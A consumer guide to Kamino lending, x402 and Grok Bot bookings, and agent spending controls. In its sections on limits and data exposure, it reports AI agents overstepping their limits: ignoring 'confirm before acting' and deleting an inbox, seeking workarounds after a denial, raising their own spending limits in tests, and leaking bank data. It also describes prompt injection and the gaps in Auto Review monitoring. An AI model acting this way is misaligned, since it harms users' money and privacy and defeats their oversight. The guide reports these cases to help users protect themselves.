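In a variable-rate pool, the borrowing rate rises slowly until the share of the pool on loan reaches a target, often 80% to 90% for stablecoins, and steeply after that. In Kamino's example, the rate is 5% when 80% of the pool is on loan and 150% when 95% is. The rate rises in a straight line between those points, so at 85%, a third of the way along, it is 5% + 145% ÷ 3, or about 53.3%. After a 15% cut of the interest, depositors would earn about 38.5%, because only 85% of the pool is on loan.

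Rates this high are meant to be temporary. They give borrowers a strong reason to repay and other people a strong reason to deposit, both of which lower the share of the pool on loan. A depositor who sees a rate of 38.5% is therefore unlikely to earn it for a full year. Such a rate is also a sign that the pool is running short of money for withdrawals.

### Borrowing against crypto

Borrowers on Kamino must deposit crypto worth more than the loan as collateral, which they can lose. Kamino relies on this collateral because it doesn't check borrowers' identity or credit and can't take them to court. Someone might still want such a loan to get dollars without selling their SOL, or to buy more crypto, which increases both their possible gains and losses.

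Kamino limits loans by their loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which is the debt divided by the value of the collateral. It sets a maximum LTV for borrowing and a higher LTV at which a loan can be liquidated, meaning other traders repay part of the debt and take some of the collateral.

Suppose a user borrows $600 in USDC against $1,000 of SOL, with a liquidation threshold of 75%. The loan-to-value ratio (LTV) starts at 60% and reaches 75% when the SOL is worth $600 ÷ 0.75 = $800, so the loan can be liquidated after a 20% fall in SOL's price. In Kamino's own example, a $7,000 loan against $10,000 of SOL reaches its 80% threshold after a 12.5% fall. SOL fell by more than 10% in June alone, according to Blockworks.

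Kamino lets liquidators close at most 10% of a position at a time. They receive a bonus that starts at 0.1% and can rise to 10% if the loan stays above the threshold. In the $600 example, a liquidator could repay $60 of the debt and take between $60.06 and $66 of SOL. The borrower would then owe $540 against roughly $735 to $740 of collateral, an LTV of about 73%. That is below the threshold, but another small drop in price would lead to another liquidation.

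The borrower keeps the USDC from the loan, so liquidation doesn't wipe out everything. But it sells SOL after the price has fallen, and the borrower won't benefit from a recovery on the SOL that was sold. Liquidators took $44.3 million of collateral on Kamino in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.78 million in the second.

Interest can also push a loan over the threshold, even if the price of SOL doesn't change:

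- At 10% a year, the $600 debt grows to $660 after 12 months. Liquidation then becomes possible once the collateral falls to $880 instead of $800.
- At 40% a year, the debt reaches $750 after about seven and a half months. That is 75% of the original $1,000, so liquidators could act without any fall in price.

How much a user can borrow also depends on the token, because Kamino counts debt in some risky tokens at more than its market value. In Kamino's example, collateral that supports an $8,000 loan in USDC supports only a $4,000 loan in BONK, a volatile token.

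A fixed-rate loan protects the borrower from a rise in interest, but it has a deadline. Kamino gives the borrower about six hours after the loan matures to repay or renew it. After that, liquidators can act even if the collateral is worth far more than the debt.

### Delayed withdrawals

When borrowers have taken everything in a Kamino pool, depositors can't withdraw until someone repays or new deposits arrive, according to Kamino's page on the risk of a shortage. *How interest rates work* therefore overstates the protection from keeping some money idle when it says "the pool guarantees lenders can exit at any time".

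Depositors can have trouble withdrawing even before the pool is empty. If borrowers have $9.5 million of a $10 million pool, only $500,000 is available, and a single large depositor could withdraw it all. High interest rates should bring in more money, but Kamino describes two situations in which they may not work quickly enough. In a market crash, borrowers may be unable to repay. An attacker could also borrow the whole pool and pay the high interest to stop other people from withdrawing their money.

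Drift, another Solana protocol, lost $285 million in an attack on April 1, and Kamino's users withdrew a net $437 million that month. Blockworks reports that interest rates rose temporarily and that Kamino had no bad debt, meaning loans that the remaining collateral can't repay. Kamino funded the report, but this is still good evidence that the system can handle large withdrawals. Some pools might still be unable to, because Kamino can't use idle money in one market to pay depositors in another.

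### Faulty code and wrong prices

Kamino's programs value collateral using prices from oracles, which are services that supply outside data to a blockchain. The main ones it uses are Pyth and Switchboard. If an oracle wrongly valued the $1,000 of SOL in the example at $700, the $600 loan would appear to have an LTV of 86% instead of 60%, and liquidators could take the borrower's collateral.

A price that is too high harms depositors instead. If an oracle valued $100 of tokens at $1,000, a borrower could take $600 in USDC and never repay it. The pool would keep the $100 of collateral and lose $500.

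Moonwell, a lending protocol on other blockchains, had a pricing error in February 2026. According to an article republished by MEXC, Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy said that ordinary automated tests catch such errors but that Moonwell had no test for "price sanity".

Large protocols can also suffer losses. In April, *The Protocol* reported a rescue effort of about $300 million for users of Aave, a major crypto lender, after a hack (Nijkerk, 2026). Other companies contributed voluntarily, and Kamino's depositors can't count on similar help.

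Kamino's separate markets should limit the damage from one bad token or price. Blockworks reports that Kamino has never had bad debt, which is reassuring after two quarters of falling crypto prices. A fault in the markets' shared code could still affect several at once.

### When a stablecoin loses its peg

Interest on a USDC deposit is also in USDC, so a depositor can earn the promised rate and still lose money if USDC falls against the dollar. In March 2023, USDC fell below 90 cents after its issuer, Circle, disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves were at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. The price recovered within days, after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. Someone who sold at 88 cents would have lost $120 on $1,000, about five years of interest at 2.38%.

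The chance of a repeat is hard to estimate. In April, *Kyriba's Integration of USDC* (Miller, 2026) reported that bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave USDC a 4.7% chance of losing its peg by the end of the year. It also mentions a sudden 47-point jump, so the odds may reflect very little trading.

Depositors who lend one stablecoin may also be exposed to losses from another. In Kamino's Ethena Market, which held $529 million in deposits at the end of June, borrowers put up a dollar token called USDe as collateral and borrow other stablecoins, such as PYUSD. If USDe lost much of its value, the collateral might no longer cover the loans, and people who had lent PYUSD could lose money even if PYUSD was still worth a dollar.

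### No deposit insurance

Many countries insure bank deposits up to a limit. MoonPay warns in its PayBox terms that the service is unregulated and that no compensation scheme applies. Under the same terms, customers use third-party services, including Kamino, at their own risk. A deposit rate of 3% or 4% on Kamino is therefore not directly comparable with the same rate on an insured savings account. Any extra interest on Kamino has to compensate for all the risks above, and a careful saver might reasonably decide that an extra 1% isn't enough.

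### What Grok adds

Grok gives users another way to reach existing markets. Crowdfund Insider's *MoonPay Adds Kamino to PayBox, Letting ChatGPT and Claude Manage Solana Lending* (2026) makes the same point about the original integration, which replaced a trading dashboard with plain-English instructions. Grok can help beginners by explaining a loan-to-value ratio (LTV), calculating the price at which liquidation starts, and comparing pools before they commit any money.

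Instructions that are easy to give can also lead to mistakes. "Borrow against my SOL" specifies neither the amount to borrow nor how much SOL to use as collateral. Solana Compass's article on the August launch cites a warning from the news site CoinDesk that AI tools still make errors when carrying out transactions, which can be expensive with a live loan. Before approving a loan, the user should check the market, both amounts, the interest rate and the liquidation price on Kamino's site.

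Grok may prove more useful for monitoring a loan than for opening one, because a loan needs attention as long as it is open. A user could schedule a Grok task that sends an alert when the LTV on the $600 loan reaches 68%. At that point the SOL would be worth about $882 and would have to fall another 9% before liquidation became possible. MoonPay hasn't documented whether scheduled tasks can read a Kamino position through PayBox, so the alert is worth testing before anyone relies on it.

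An alert helps only if the user can act on it. When the SOL is worth $882, repaying $100 would bring the LTV down to about 57%. To do that, the user needs $100 in USDC in the wallet and, in the usual mode, has to be awake to approve the payment. Crypto trades all night, and the price can pass the threshold between two scheduled checks. Borrowing $400 instead of $600 at the start would protect the user better than any alert, since the SOL could then fall by almost 47% before liquidation.

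## Booking restaurants and flights

Grok and Grok Bot can both book a table or a flight. Grok, the chatbot, uses PayBox to pay a service built for software to use, and that service makes the booking. Grok Bot opens an ordinary booking site in its browser and fills in the form. If the site requires payment, the Bot can pay with a single-use card from Link.

PayBox works only with the few booking services that have set up support for it. Grok Bot can try almost any site, though some will block it. Since November, Grok Bot has also been able to phone restaurants.

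### How x402 works

Grok's bookings rely on the x402 payment protocol. Suppose a service charges 5 USDC to hold a table for two at 7:30 on Friday. The exchange would go like this:

1. The software sends the service an ordinary web request for the table.
2. The service's server replies with status code 402 and the terms: 5 USDC, the blockchain to use and the address to pay.
3. The user approves the payment, and the wallet signs an authorization for it.
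4. The software repeats the request with the signed authorization attached as proof of payment.
5. The service checks the signature and collects the 5 USDC.
6. The service responds with the reservation.

Many services leave the fifth step to a facilitator, a company that processes the payment for them. Fireblocks' *x402 protocol reference* splits this step into "verify", which checks the signature without moving any money, and "settle", which reports the result of the payment on the blockchain. An authorization can pass the check and still fail to settle, for example if the user has spent the USDC in the meantime.

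MoonPay (2026) publishes a command-line tool for developers that detects a 402 reply, signs the payment and repeats the request automatically. PayBox presumably does much the same, but in its usual mode it waits for the user's passkey. MoonPay Commerce, the company's merchant service, tells developers to confirm the amount, blockchain and recipient with the user before every payment. Its x402 service has no test version, so even a trial payment costs real USDC.

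If the service collects 5 USDC and the restaurant then turns out to be full, none of these six steps returns the money, so the user has to rely on the service's refund policy.

Coinbase has given the x402 protocol to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the x402 Foundation on 14 July to maintain it. The new foundation's 40 members include MoonPay, Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and Google. It handles governance and funding, while anyone can contribute to the technical work, according to the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation*. The July member list includes American Express, which owns the restaurant-booking company Resy, but no airlines.

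Most x402 payments are tiny. Solana Compass' *MoonPay launches PayBox letting Claude and ChatGPT users trade on Solana* cites 75 million transactions worth $24 million in the 30 days before PayBox's launch, an average of 32 cents. The protocol works for small automatic payments, but this is weak evidence of how well it would work for a plane ticket costing several hundred dollars.

### What PayBox can book

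The published reports name four services that PayBox could reach at its launch in July:

| Service | Used for | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRes.dev | Restaurant reservations | The Block, Solana Compass |
| Resy | Paying to hold a restaurant reservation | Roberts |
| Brij (BRIJ.fi) | Flights | The Block, Solana Compass, Roberts |
| Purch.xyz | Online shopping | The Block, Solana Compass |

The Block and Roberts agree about flights, but for restaurants The Block names AgentRes and Roberts names Resy. Both could be right if AgentRes books tables at restaurants that use Resy, but neither report mentions such a connection. Resy has announced reservations inside ChatGPT for its US restaurants, but that integration doesn't cover Grok.

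It is unclear which booking services MoonPay has added since then. In July it promised new integrations every week, but when PayBox came to Grok a month later, The Paypers listed the same three categories (restaurants, travel and retail) and named no services. Before moving any money into PayBox, users can ask Grok which booking services it can reach.

Shopping through PayBox may have become harder. Roberts reported in July that PayBox could shop on Amazon, but Amazon has since blocked other companies' agents, and MoonPay hasn't said whether PayBox can still place orders there.

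MoonPay's *How AI agents actually pay for things* says merchant acceptance is the current limit on what agents can buy. A restaurant's booking system has to recognize that software is paying and accept the payment. Local rules can also block payments. According to Stripe's *x402*, Stripe offers stablecoin payments to businesses in every US state except New York, so a restaurant in Manhattan can't take x402 payments through Stripe.

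### Booking websites and phone calls with Grok Bot

Grok Bot can use the same booking page as everyone else, so the restaurant or airline doesn't need to support x402. Many reservations also require no payment.

However, booking pages are hard for an agent to use. The user guide *A deep dive into Grok Bot* warns that page layouts change, that sites block data center IP addresses, and that a click can look successful when the server has rejected it. It recommends telling the Bot to save screenshots and confirmation numbers as it goes.

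If an airline's site blocks the Bot's cloud computer, the user can turn on "Route traffic through this computer" in the desktop app's settings. The Bot's traffic then reaches the site from the internet address of the user's own computer. This may help if the block is caused by a shared address, but it doesn't give the Bot permission to use a site that bans agents. The setting applies to every Bot on the account, so it is best to turn it off after the booking.

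Some restaurants only take bookings by phone, and Grok Bot has been able to call them since 4 November. The app shows whom the Bot is about to call and dials only after the user presses "Call". The user can follow a live transcript, answer the Bot's questions in the chat, and take over the call. The Bot must disclose that it is a virtual assistant. *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) lists scheduling appointments among the uses and states that the user is the caller of record.

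On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* (2026) described a calling feature in Grok. The details closely match Grok Bot's calls, so this is probably the same feature.

To book a table, the Bot needs the date, time, party size, name and any allergies. It also needs instructions for what to do if the requested time is full, since asking for "around 7:30" could result in a 9:00 reservation. If the restaurant asks for a card number over the phone, the user should take over the call.

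### Booking a flight step by step

Suppose a traveler called Kate wants to fly from Boston to Lisbon. Her passport gives her name as Katherine Anne Miller. She could send Grok Bot this instruction:

> Find a round trip from Boston (BOS) to Lisbon (LIS) for one adult, leaving Friday, March 12, 2027, and returning Saturday, March 20. The total must be under $800, including taxes and one checked bag each way. Show me three options with their change and cancellation terms, and check each price on the airline's own site. After I choose, enter my name exactly as Katherine Anne Miller, don't add insurance or a paid seat, and stop at the last page before payment. Don't accept the fare rules or request payment until I reply.

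Fare rules are legal terms, and SpaceXAI advises users to set an explicit boundary for accepting those as well as for purchases.

After Kate picks a flight, the Bot fills in the form and stops. She then opens Agent Computer and compares the airline's page with her passport and her plans. The prices here are invented:

| Detail | What the page should show | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Leaves Friday 12 March, lands Saturday 13 March; returns 20 March | Kate books a hotel for the wrong first night |
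| Airports | BOS and LIS both ways | In a city with several airports, the Bot picks a distant one |
| Passenger | Katherine Anne Miller | The Bot copies "Kate Miller" from her saved contact details |
| Baggage | One checked bag each way | The fare includes only a cabin bag |
| Fare rules | The fee for a change, and any fare difference | "Changes allowed" still costs $200 |
| Total | $618 fare + $140 for bags = $758 | The airline adds the bags on a later page |
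| Cancellation | A refund to the card, a credit or nothing | "Refundable" means a voucher that expires |

Kate should check this page before she approves the payment. When she tells the Bot to go ahead, it sends Link a spend request for $758, which she should approve quickly, while the page is still open. If she approves a rough price before the Bot has entered her details, she may end up with a card for the wrong amount.

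Kate should also use her own email address for the booking. All of a user's Bots can share one address for receiving mail, but incoming messages don't wake a Bot unless the user has set up a routine for them. If the Bot gives the airline that address, Kate might miss a notice that her flight now leaves three hours earlier.

After the payment, she should ask for the airline's ticket number as well as the booking reference, because a reservation can have a reference before the airline has issued a ticket. She can check both on the airline's site.

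Grok would need the same details to book through Brij, but the approval works differently. The "destination" on PayBox's approval screen is the recipient of the money, not the travel destination, Lisbon, and MoonPay lists no field for the passenger name or travel date. Kate would therefore need Grok to repeat the full itinerary, the name and the cancellation terms before she used her passkey.

She would also need enough USDC. Buying $758 worth by card could cost about $36 in fees at MoonPay's maximum European rate, which might cancel out any saving on the fare.

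### Why a booking is riskier than buying goods

A mistake in a flight booking can be harder to fix than one in a shopping order, where a shopper can often return shoes in the wrong size. An airline ticket is for a named person on a specific flight. Airlines usually correct small spelling mistakes but rarely let customers transfer a ticket to someone else. If the Bot books a flight for 12 May instead of 12 March, a new ticket may cost more than the original.

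Fares can also change while the user is deciding. If Kate's fare rises by $35 before the Bot pays, the total becomes $793. That is within her $800 limit, but the Link card covers only $758, so the Bot needs her approval for the higher amount. If the seats at that price have sold out or the page has timed out, the Bot may have to start again. The airline may not hold the fare for as long as the Link request stays open, so it is better not to start a booking just before going to bed or into a meeting.

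If the fare rises after the user approves an x402 payment, the purchase should require new payment terms and another passkey approval, because the signed authorization covers the original amount. Neither MoonPay nor Brij appears to have published how long a quoted fare lasts.

Single-use cards create some problems of their own:

- Separate charges. A travel agency may sell the flight while the airline charges for the bag. A card for one purchase can't pay both, so the bag needs another spend request.
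- No-show fees. Some restaurants take a card number and charge it only if the guests don't arrive. A Link card may expire within hours, so it may not work as a guarantee for a dinner next week. The user can enter their own card on the restaurant's page instead.
- Card checks. Some airlines ask passengers to show the payment card at check-in, and nobody can show a temporary number on a plastic card. The fare rules or payment page may mention this.

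The user should check what a restaurant payment is for before approving it. A $5 charge to hold a table might come off the bill, go to the booking service as a fee, or be a deposit that the restaurant keeps if the party cancels late. Roberts doesn't say which applies to Resy payments through PayBox, and reports that it is unclear how PayBox will handle mistaken purchases.

If someone books a flight to or from the United States directly with an airline at least a week before departure, federal rules require the airline to either let them cancel without a penalty within 24 hours or hold the fare for 24 hours without payment. Kate should confirm which option applies before she pays, then reread the confirmation email the same day. The rule doesn't bind online travel agencies, so she shouldn't assume that a booking through Brij has the same protection.

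### No independent test of Grok's bookings

No independent test of restaurant or flight bookings through Grok or Grok Bot appears to exist as of early December 2026. MoonPay's announcement for Grok lists "book my flight" as a sample request but gives no success rate.

The closest evidence comes from Bain's *Is the Airline Industry Ready for Agent-Led Bookings*, which doesn't name Grok. Bain tried to book flights with several major European and North American airlines and two large online travel agencies, using travel agencies' plugins, agents that control a browser, and AI-generated airline links. None of the three methods reliably reached the payment page, the point at which Bain counted an attempt as successful.

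The browser agents are the most relevant to Grok Bot. They regularly got stuck on date pickers and fare selectors, sometimes for 10 to 20 minutes, before giving up and going to a travel agency or price-comparison site. CAPTCHAs, identity checks, selecting extras and session timeouts also stopped them. Agents have improved quickly, so Grok Bot may well do better now. But Bain's test was also easy in one important way, because an agent could pass without buying a ticket or getting the passenger's name right.

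The agents had less trouble with travel agencies' sites than with airlines' own. In a separate test of flight searches, Bain found that three major language models consulted airline websites directly only about 5% of the time. Someone who lets the Bot choose the site may therefore end up with an agency booking. This can be fine for a simple trip, but the traveler may have to go through the agency to change the flight or get a refund. If the Bot can't finish booking on the airline's site, Kate can ask it for the flight numbers and book there herself.

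## Setting limits on what the agent may spend

A household that has an agent buy detergent and paper towels every few weeks may want spending rules that cover more than one purchase, and Grok Bot, Link and PayBox all offer some. Users write Grok Bot's limits in ordinary language, which an AI model has to interpret. Link and PayBox can compare a payment with a numerical limit and refuse it if it is over.

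| Control | Who sets it | Who enforces it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary in the request | The user | The Bot's own AI model | Whatever the user writes |
| Auto Review rules | The user or a company administrator | A separate AI model | Risky actions by the Bot |
| Network allowlist | An Enterprise administrator | Grok Bot's cloud | Websites the Bot's computer can reach |
| Approval of a spend request | The user | Link | One purchase, up to a stated amount |
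| Link's spending limits | Link | Link | Amounts per transaction, per day and per 30 days |
| PayBox permissions | The user | PayBox | Wallets, amounts, merchants, blockchains and contracts |

### Boundaries and approvals in Grok Bot

SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot security* describes a limit stated in the request itself as the strongest boundary. That is true in the sense that a request can express almost any limit, such as which shops are acceptable or when to give up, but the limit works only if the Bot follows it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

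An Auto Review card in the chat offers three choices. "Allow once" permits only the proposed action, "Always allow" permits it and can also save a rule for similar actions, and "Deny" blocks the proposed action.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that agents look for another way to do a task after a user refuses a request. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent try a different approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. A Bot that can't order from one shop might likewise try another, so it helps to follow a denial with a message such as "Stop, and don't try another shop or payment method."

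A card in an active chat stays open until the user answers it, but a card for background work, such as a scheduled routine, expires. SpaceXAI has published two figures for the time limit, about 10 minutes and 30 minutes, so it is safer to plan on 10.

After that, the action doesn't run, but the expired card may offer "Always allow this in the future". According to SpaceXAI, choosing this option saves the proposed rule without running the action. Someone who chooses it to rescue a missed detergent order would give the Bot a standing permission without placing the order. It's better to ask the Bot to try again.

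### What Auto Review checks

Auto Review covers typed commands, plugin calls, the Bot's use of its browser and other programs, changes to routines, and work that the Bot hands to other agents. It can let an action run, ask the user or block it. Users can add two kinds of rule under Settings → General → Auto-review:

- **Ask first** rules always stop a matching action until the user decides.
- **Allow automatically** rules let a matching action run, unless the review finds another reason to stop it.

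If an action matches both kinds of rule, the Ask first rule applies. Suppose one rule lets the Bot add products to a cart automatically and another makes it ask before placing an order. Clicking a "Buy now" button does both, so the Bot has to ask.

SpaceXAI recommends narrow rules and warns against ones like "allow everything in the browser", because websites change. Rules apply only to the desktop installation where they were added, so a user who installs Grok Bot on a second computer has to add them again.

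SpaceXAI says Auto Review "does not review every side effect". For example, it doesn't review most settings changes and memory writes, which are notes that a Bot saves for later tasks. A Bot could therefore save a mistaken note about which shops the user accepts, and Auto Review might not check it. The company tells customers to use Auto Review alongside explicit boundaries and least privilege, which means giving the Bot only the access it needs. It also recommends controls that don't depend on a model's judgment.

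A test by Yan gives some evidence of how well an AI model applies such rules. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 sort 120 software tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting files, and simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked, and blocked 4% that they shouldn't have. When Yan repeated the test on 10 deliberately difficult tools, five got different labels from one run to the next. Auto Review may do better because it sees the action the Bot is about to take, while Yan's model saw only general descriptions of the tools, but a household shouldn't rely on Auto Review as the only safeguard against an unwanted payment.

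### Controls for company administrators

Companies on Cursor's Enterprise plan get several controls that individuals and smaller teams don't. Of the many that SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* describes, four can help to control purchases:

- Enforce Auto-review prevents employees from turning Auto Review off. The setting is off by default, and administrators can exempt a group from it.
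- Team Auto-review rules apply to every employee's Bots. Employees can add stricter rules of their own but can't remove the company's.
- Network Controls can restrict the Bots' computers to a list of websites.
- Action Recording logs what each Bot did and whether Auto Review or a person allowed it. It is also off by default.

Network Controls is the most useful of these for limiting where a Bot shops, because it doesn't depend on a model's interpretation. If a company lists only two shops, plus the destinations the Bot's computer needs to function, the computer can't open a third shop's website. Without a policy, the computer can reach any site. To cut off a service completely, administrators have to block both its plugin and its website.

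### Link's own spending limits

Link limits how much an agent can spend per transaction, per day and per 30 days, though some customers may have no limit for one or more of these. Stripe lets agents look up each limit, the amount used and the amount remaining.

The customer doesn't choose these limits. Link says the maximum can depend on the customer's purchase behavior and on the agent, can't be increased, and resets daily. The reset presumably doesn't help someone who has used up the 30-day allowance. In May, the guide to Stripe's command-line tool listed a cap of $500 per spend request, but the current documentation gives no general figure. Users can ask Grok Bot to look up their account's limits.

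Link doesn't document a way for customers to lower these limits either, so they can't set the 30-day limit to a household budget of $150.

Disconnecting the agent is the strongest control that Link gives the customer, since unused cards then expire too. Link lists charges that arrive after a disconnection among the problems its support team handles, so customers may want to check Activity for a few days afterward. Disconnecting Link also doesn't sign the Bot out of any shops or delete a card saved in Vault.

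### From approving each charge to approving a budget

When Link opened to agents in April 2026, customers had to review every request. Hill wrote that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without further approval. A setup screen for budgets appeared in August. By 2 December, Link's website was offering customers the choice to approve the amount of each purchase or approve a budget and "let your agent ...".

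It is still unclear whether budgets work with Grok Bot. The same page of Link's website lists Grok Bot among the agents that can use the wallet, but doesn't specify which of them support budgets. Other evidence points the other way:

- Link's FAQ, in a copy from 23 November, still requires a passkey, Face ID or Touch ID for every purchase.
- Stripe's overview for developers, in a copy from 26 November, still describes customers approving a spend request for each specific purchase.
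- The details that Stripe lists for a spend request don't include a budget.

The website copy is the newest of these, so the FAQ may be out of date. Another possibility is that Link is introducing budgets for some agents before others. Until Link or SpaceXAI confirms that Grok Bot supports budgets, users should expect to approve each purchase and avoid scheduling orders for times when they can't answer their phone.

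Link's short description doesn't specify how long a budget lasts, whether it can exclude shops, or what happens to an order that exceeds it, so anyone who does see a budget option should find out.

### PayBox's two modes

PayBox, which connects to the Grok chatbot, has offered a similar choice since July. Users can approve every transaction with a passkey (Always Ask) or set limits in advance (Autonomous). Solana Compass reports that both modes are available in Grok. In its own announcement for Grok, MoonPay mentions user-defined limits but otherwise describes only transactions that the user approves with a passkey.

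MoonPay's help page lists a third mode, "Approve above limit", in which small transactions run automatically and those above the limit need the passkey. With a $25 limit, a $10 payment would go through automatically, but a $40 swap would wait for approval. This mode would suit many people better than the other two, but MoonPay hasn't confirmed that Grok users get it.

MoonPay's *How agent connections work in PayBox* explains how the limits work. Each connected agent has a "grant", a set of permissions that can specify:

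- the wallets, cards and other credentials the agent may use
- the operations it may request, such as signing a transaction
- a spending limit
- the merchants, blockchains and contracts it may deal with
- the approval mode

Changing these limits requires a new passkey approval, which MoonPay says prevents both the agent and anyone who hijacks the conversation from loosening them.

MoonPay doesn't specify whether the spending limit applies per transaction, per day or per month. If it applies to each transaction, a $50 limit would still allow 20 payments of $50, or $1,000 in total. Keeping little money in the wallet caps the total however the limit is applied. MoonPay advises starting with one wallet and a low limit.

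A user can revoke Grok's access in the PayBox dashboard without affecting other agents. The "kill switch" in the account settings cuts off every agent, including Grok, at once.

### A $150 monthly limit for household supplies

Suppose a user wants Grok Bot to buy household supplies from Target and Walmart, for no more than $150 a month. The standing instruction could be:

> When I ask you to restock, buy toilet paper, paper towels, dish soap, laundry detergent and trash bags. Buy only from target.com or walmart.com, and only items that the shop itself sells. Don't use another shop, even if it's cheaper. Spend no more than $150 in a calendar month, including tax, delivery and tips. Keep a list of completed orders and read it before you shop. Show me the cart, this order's total and the month's total, and wait for my reply before you request payment. Pay only with Link. Don't accept a subscription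 or membership. If an item is unavailable or an order would take the month over $150, stop and tell me.

The user starts each order in the chat, so an Auto Review request won't expire after a few minutes. The Auto Review rules could be:

- Ask first before placing an order or entering card details on any website.
- Ask first before creating a Link spend request or raising its amount.
- Ask first before adding anything to a cart at a shop other than Target or Walmart.
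- Allow automatically when searching for products on target.com or walmart.com.

The user should also remove any card from Vault and leave Link's approval for each purchase in place.

None of this creates a firm monthly limit, because the Bot keeps the running total and can get it wrong. A separate debit card would set a firmer limit. The user could move $150 into its account each month, turn off overdrafts, and make it the only payment method in Link. The bank would then decline most charges above the balance. However, Link may not accept every card, and the bank could decline a legitimate order because of an old authorization hold.

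Suppose the user has spent $45 at Target this month, and the Bot finds the remaining items at a third shop for $90. The order would bring the month's total to $135, which is within the $150 limit.

| Control | Effect on the $90 order |
|---|---|
| Named shops in the instruction | Should stop it, if the Bot follows the instruction |
| Ask first rules | Should pause it, if Auto Review recognizes the action |
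| Link's own limits | Probably none, since $90 is a modest amount |
| Separate card with $105 left | None |
| Denying the spend request | Stops it, because Link doesn't issue a card |
| A $150 Link budget, if available | None, unless the budget can exclude shops |
| Enterprise network allowlist | Stops it, because the shop's website won't open |

If the Bot doesn't follow the instruction and Auto Review misses the action, the user can still stop the order by checking the seller's name as well as the amount and denying the spend request. With a budget that covered any shop, the $90 payment could go through without the user seeing it.

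PayBox's permissions suit this problem better, because a grant can name the allowed merchants and PayBox would refuse a request to pay any other merchant. But PayBox works with Grok rather than Grok Bot, its card support may still be unfinished, and most household shops don't take x402 payments.

### How carefully people review an agent's requests

Much depends on how often users deny bad requests. In an August 2026 test by Yan, 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of email, travel and other errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the tasks required. Those seven included two purchases that nobody had requested, $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

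One group had to approve or deny every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred 10 to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. People in the third group first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money. The table shows how many people approved a purchase when the agent asked.

| Unrequested action | Approved every action individually | AI model referred risky actions | Wrote their own rules |
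|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The second group's setup is the most like Auto Review. Its AI model detected every unrequested action, but the participants still approved almost half of them, so better detection wouldn't have helped.

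Letting people write their own rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% when people approved each action individually. This was mainly because the people writing rules rarely used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and for 31 of the 35 rules about money, so most decisions came back to them later. An Ask first rule in Grok Bot can fail in the same way. It stops the Bot, but the user may then press "Allow once" without much thought.

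Yan's experiment can't show why this group approved more. People in the group saw only the requests that their own rules sent back to them, and Yan recruited some of them after the other two groups were complete, although the gap was similar among the 94 participants from the initial recruitment. Nobody was spending real money, and people may be more careful with their own. But the session lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show what happens after months of routine approvals.

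Studies of programmers suggest that the habit gets worse with repetition. *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep working, and shouldn't count as evidence of growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of incidents in which AI agents mishandled files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, sometimes because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear (some reports fit both descriptions). Because the study covered only incidents, it can't show how often review prevents harm. A Link request is also easier to understand than a programming command, since it names a seller and an amount.

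### When a budget is worth it

Approving each charge works best when the charges are few and the user has a reason to look at them. In Yan's experiment, people who approved all 18 actions took an average of 142 seconds, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, a household that places three orders a month would save 24 seconds a month by using a budget. Checking the cart properly takes longer, perhaps two minutes an order, but six minutes a month is still reasonable for a chance to catch the wrong shop or product.

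For very small payments, a small budget with a fixed list of sellers makes more sense than approving each one. x402 transactions averaged 32 cents in the month before PayBox's launch. Approving 100 of them individually would take about 13 minutes and protect $32, and hardly anyone would still be reading the requests by the end. A budget might also be safer, because users with fewer requests to review can give more attention to the large ones.

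A budget limits how much a user can lose, but bad purchases can still go through within that limit. Approving each purchase gives the user a chance to catch them, though a third of the people in Yan's most careful group still accepted the lounge pass. For household supplies, the best arrangement would be to approve small repeat orders from the two named shops automatically and require a passkey for everything else. Yan similarly suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, amount or purpose. Neither Link nor SpaceXAI has documented a way to set this up for Grok Bot's purchases, so for now it is better to approve each order individually and check the seller's name.

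## How payment data and money can be exposed

Approving each order and checking the seller's name prevents most of the ways Grok Bot could overspend, but doesn't control what the Bot can read or share. Data or money can still be exposed through the cloud computer that all of a user's Bots share, a card number the user gives the Bot, or prompt injection. Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or file that makes an AI agent follow instructions from someone other than its user.

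The public record includes real incidents, researchers' demonstrations and dangers that are still hypothetical:

| Event in 2026 | Product | Harm | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes crypto from a wallet tied to Grok's X account (May) | Grok and Bankr | $150,000 to $200,000, most of it reportedly returned | Documented theft |
| A Bot posts its user's bank data in a company Slack (October) | Grok Bot | Colleagues could see private finances | Documented leak |
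| Musk posts a screenshot of a LEGO order (October) | Grok Bot | Addresses and order details became public | Documented, but Musk's own mistake |
| Researchers extract users' chat histories (August) | Grok | None known | Demonstration |
| Agents raise their own spending limits (reported in November) | Crypto wallets for agents | None | Controlled tests |
| A product page redirects a purchase | Grok Bot | None known | Conjecture |

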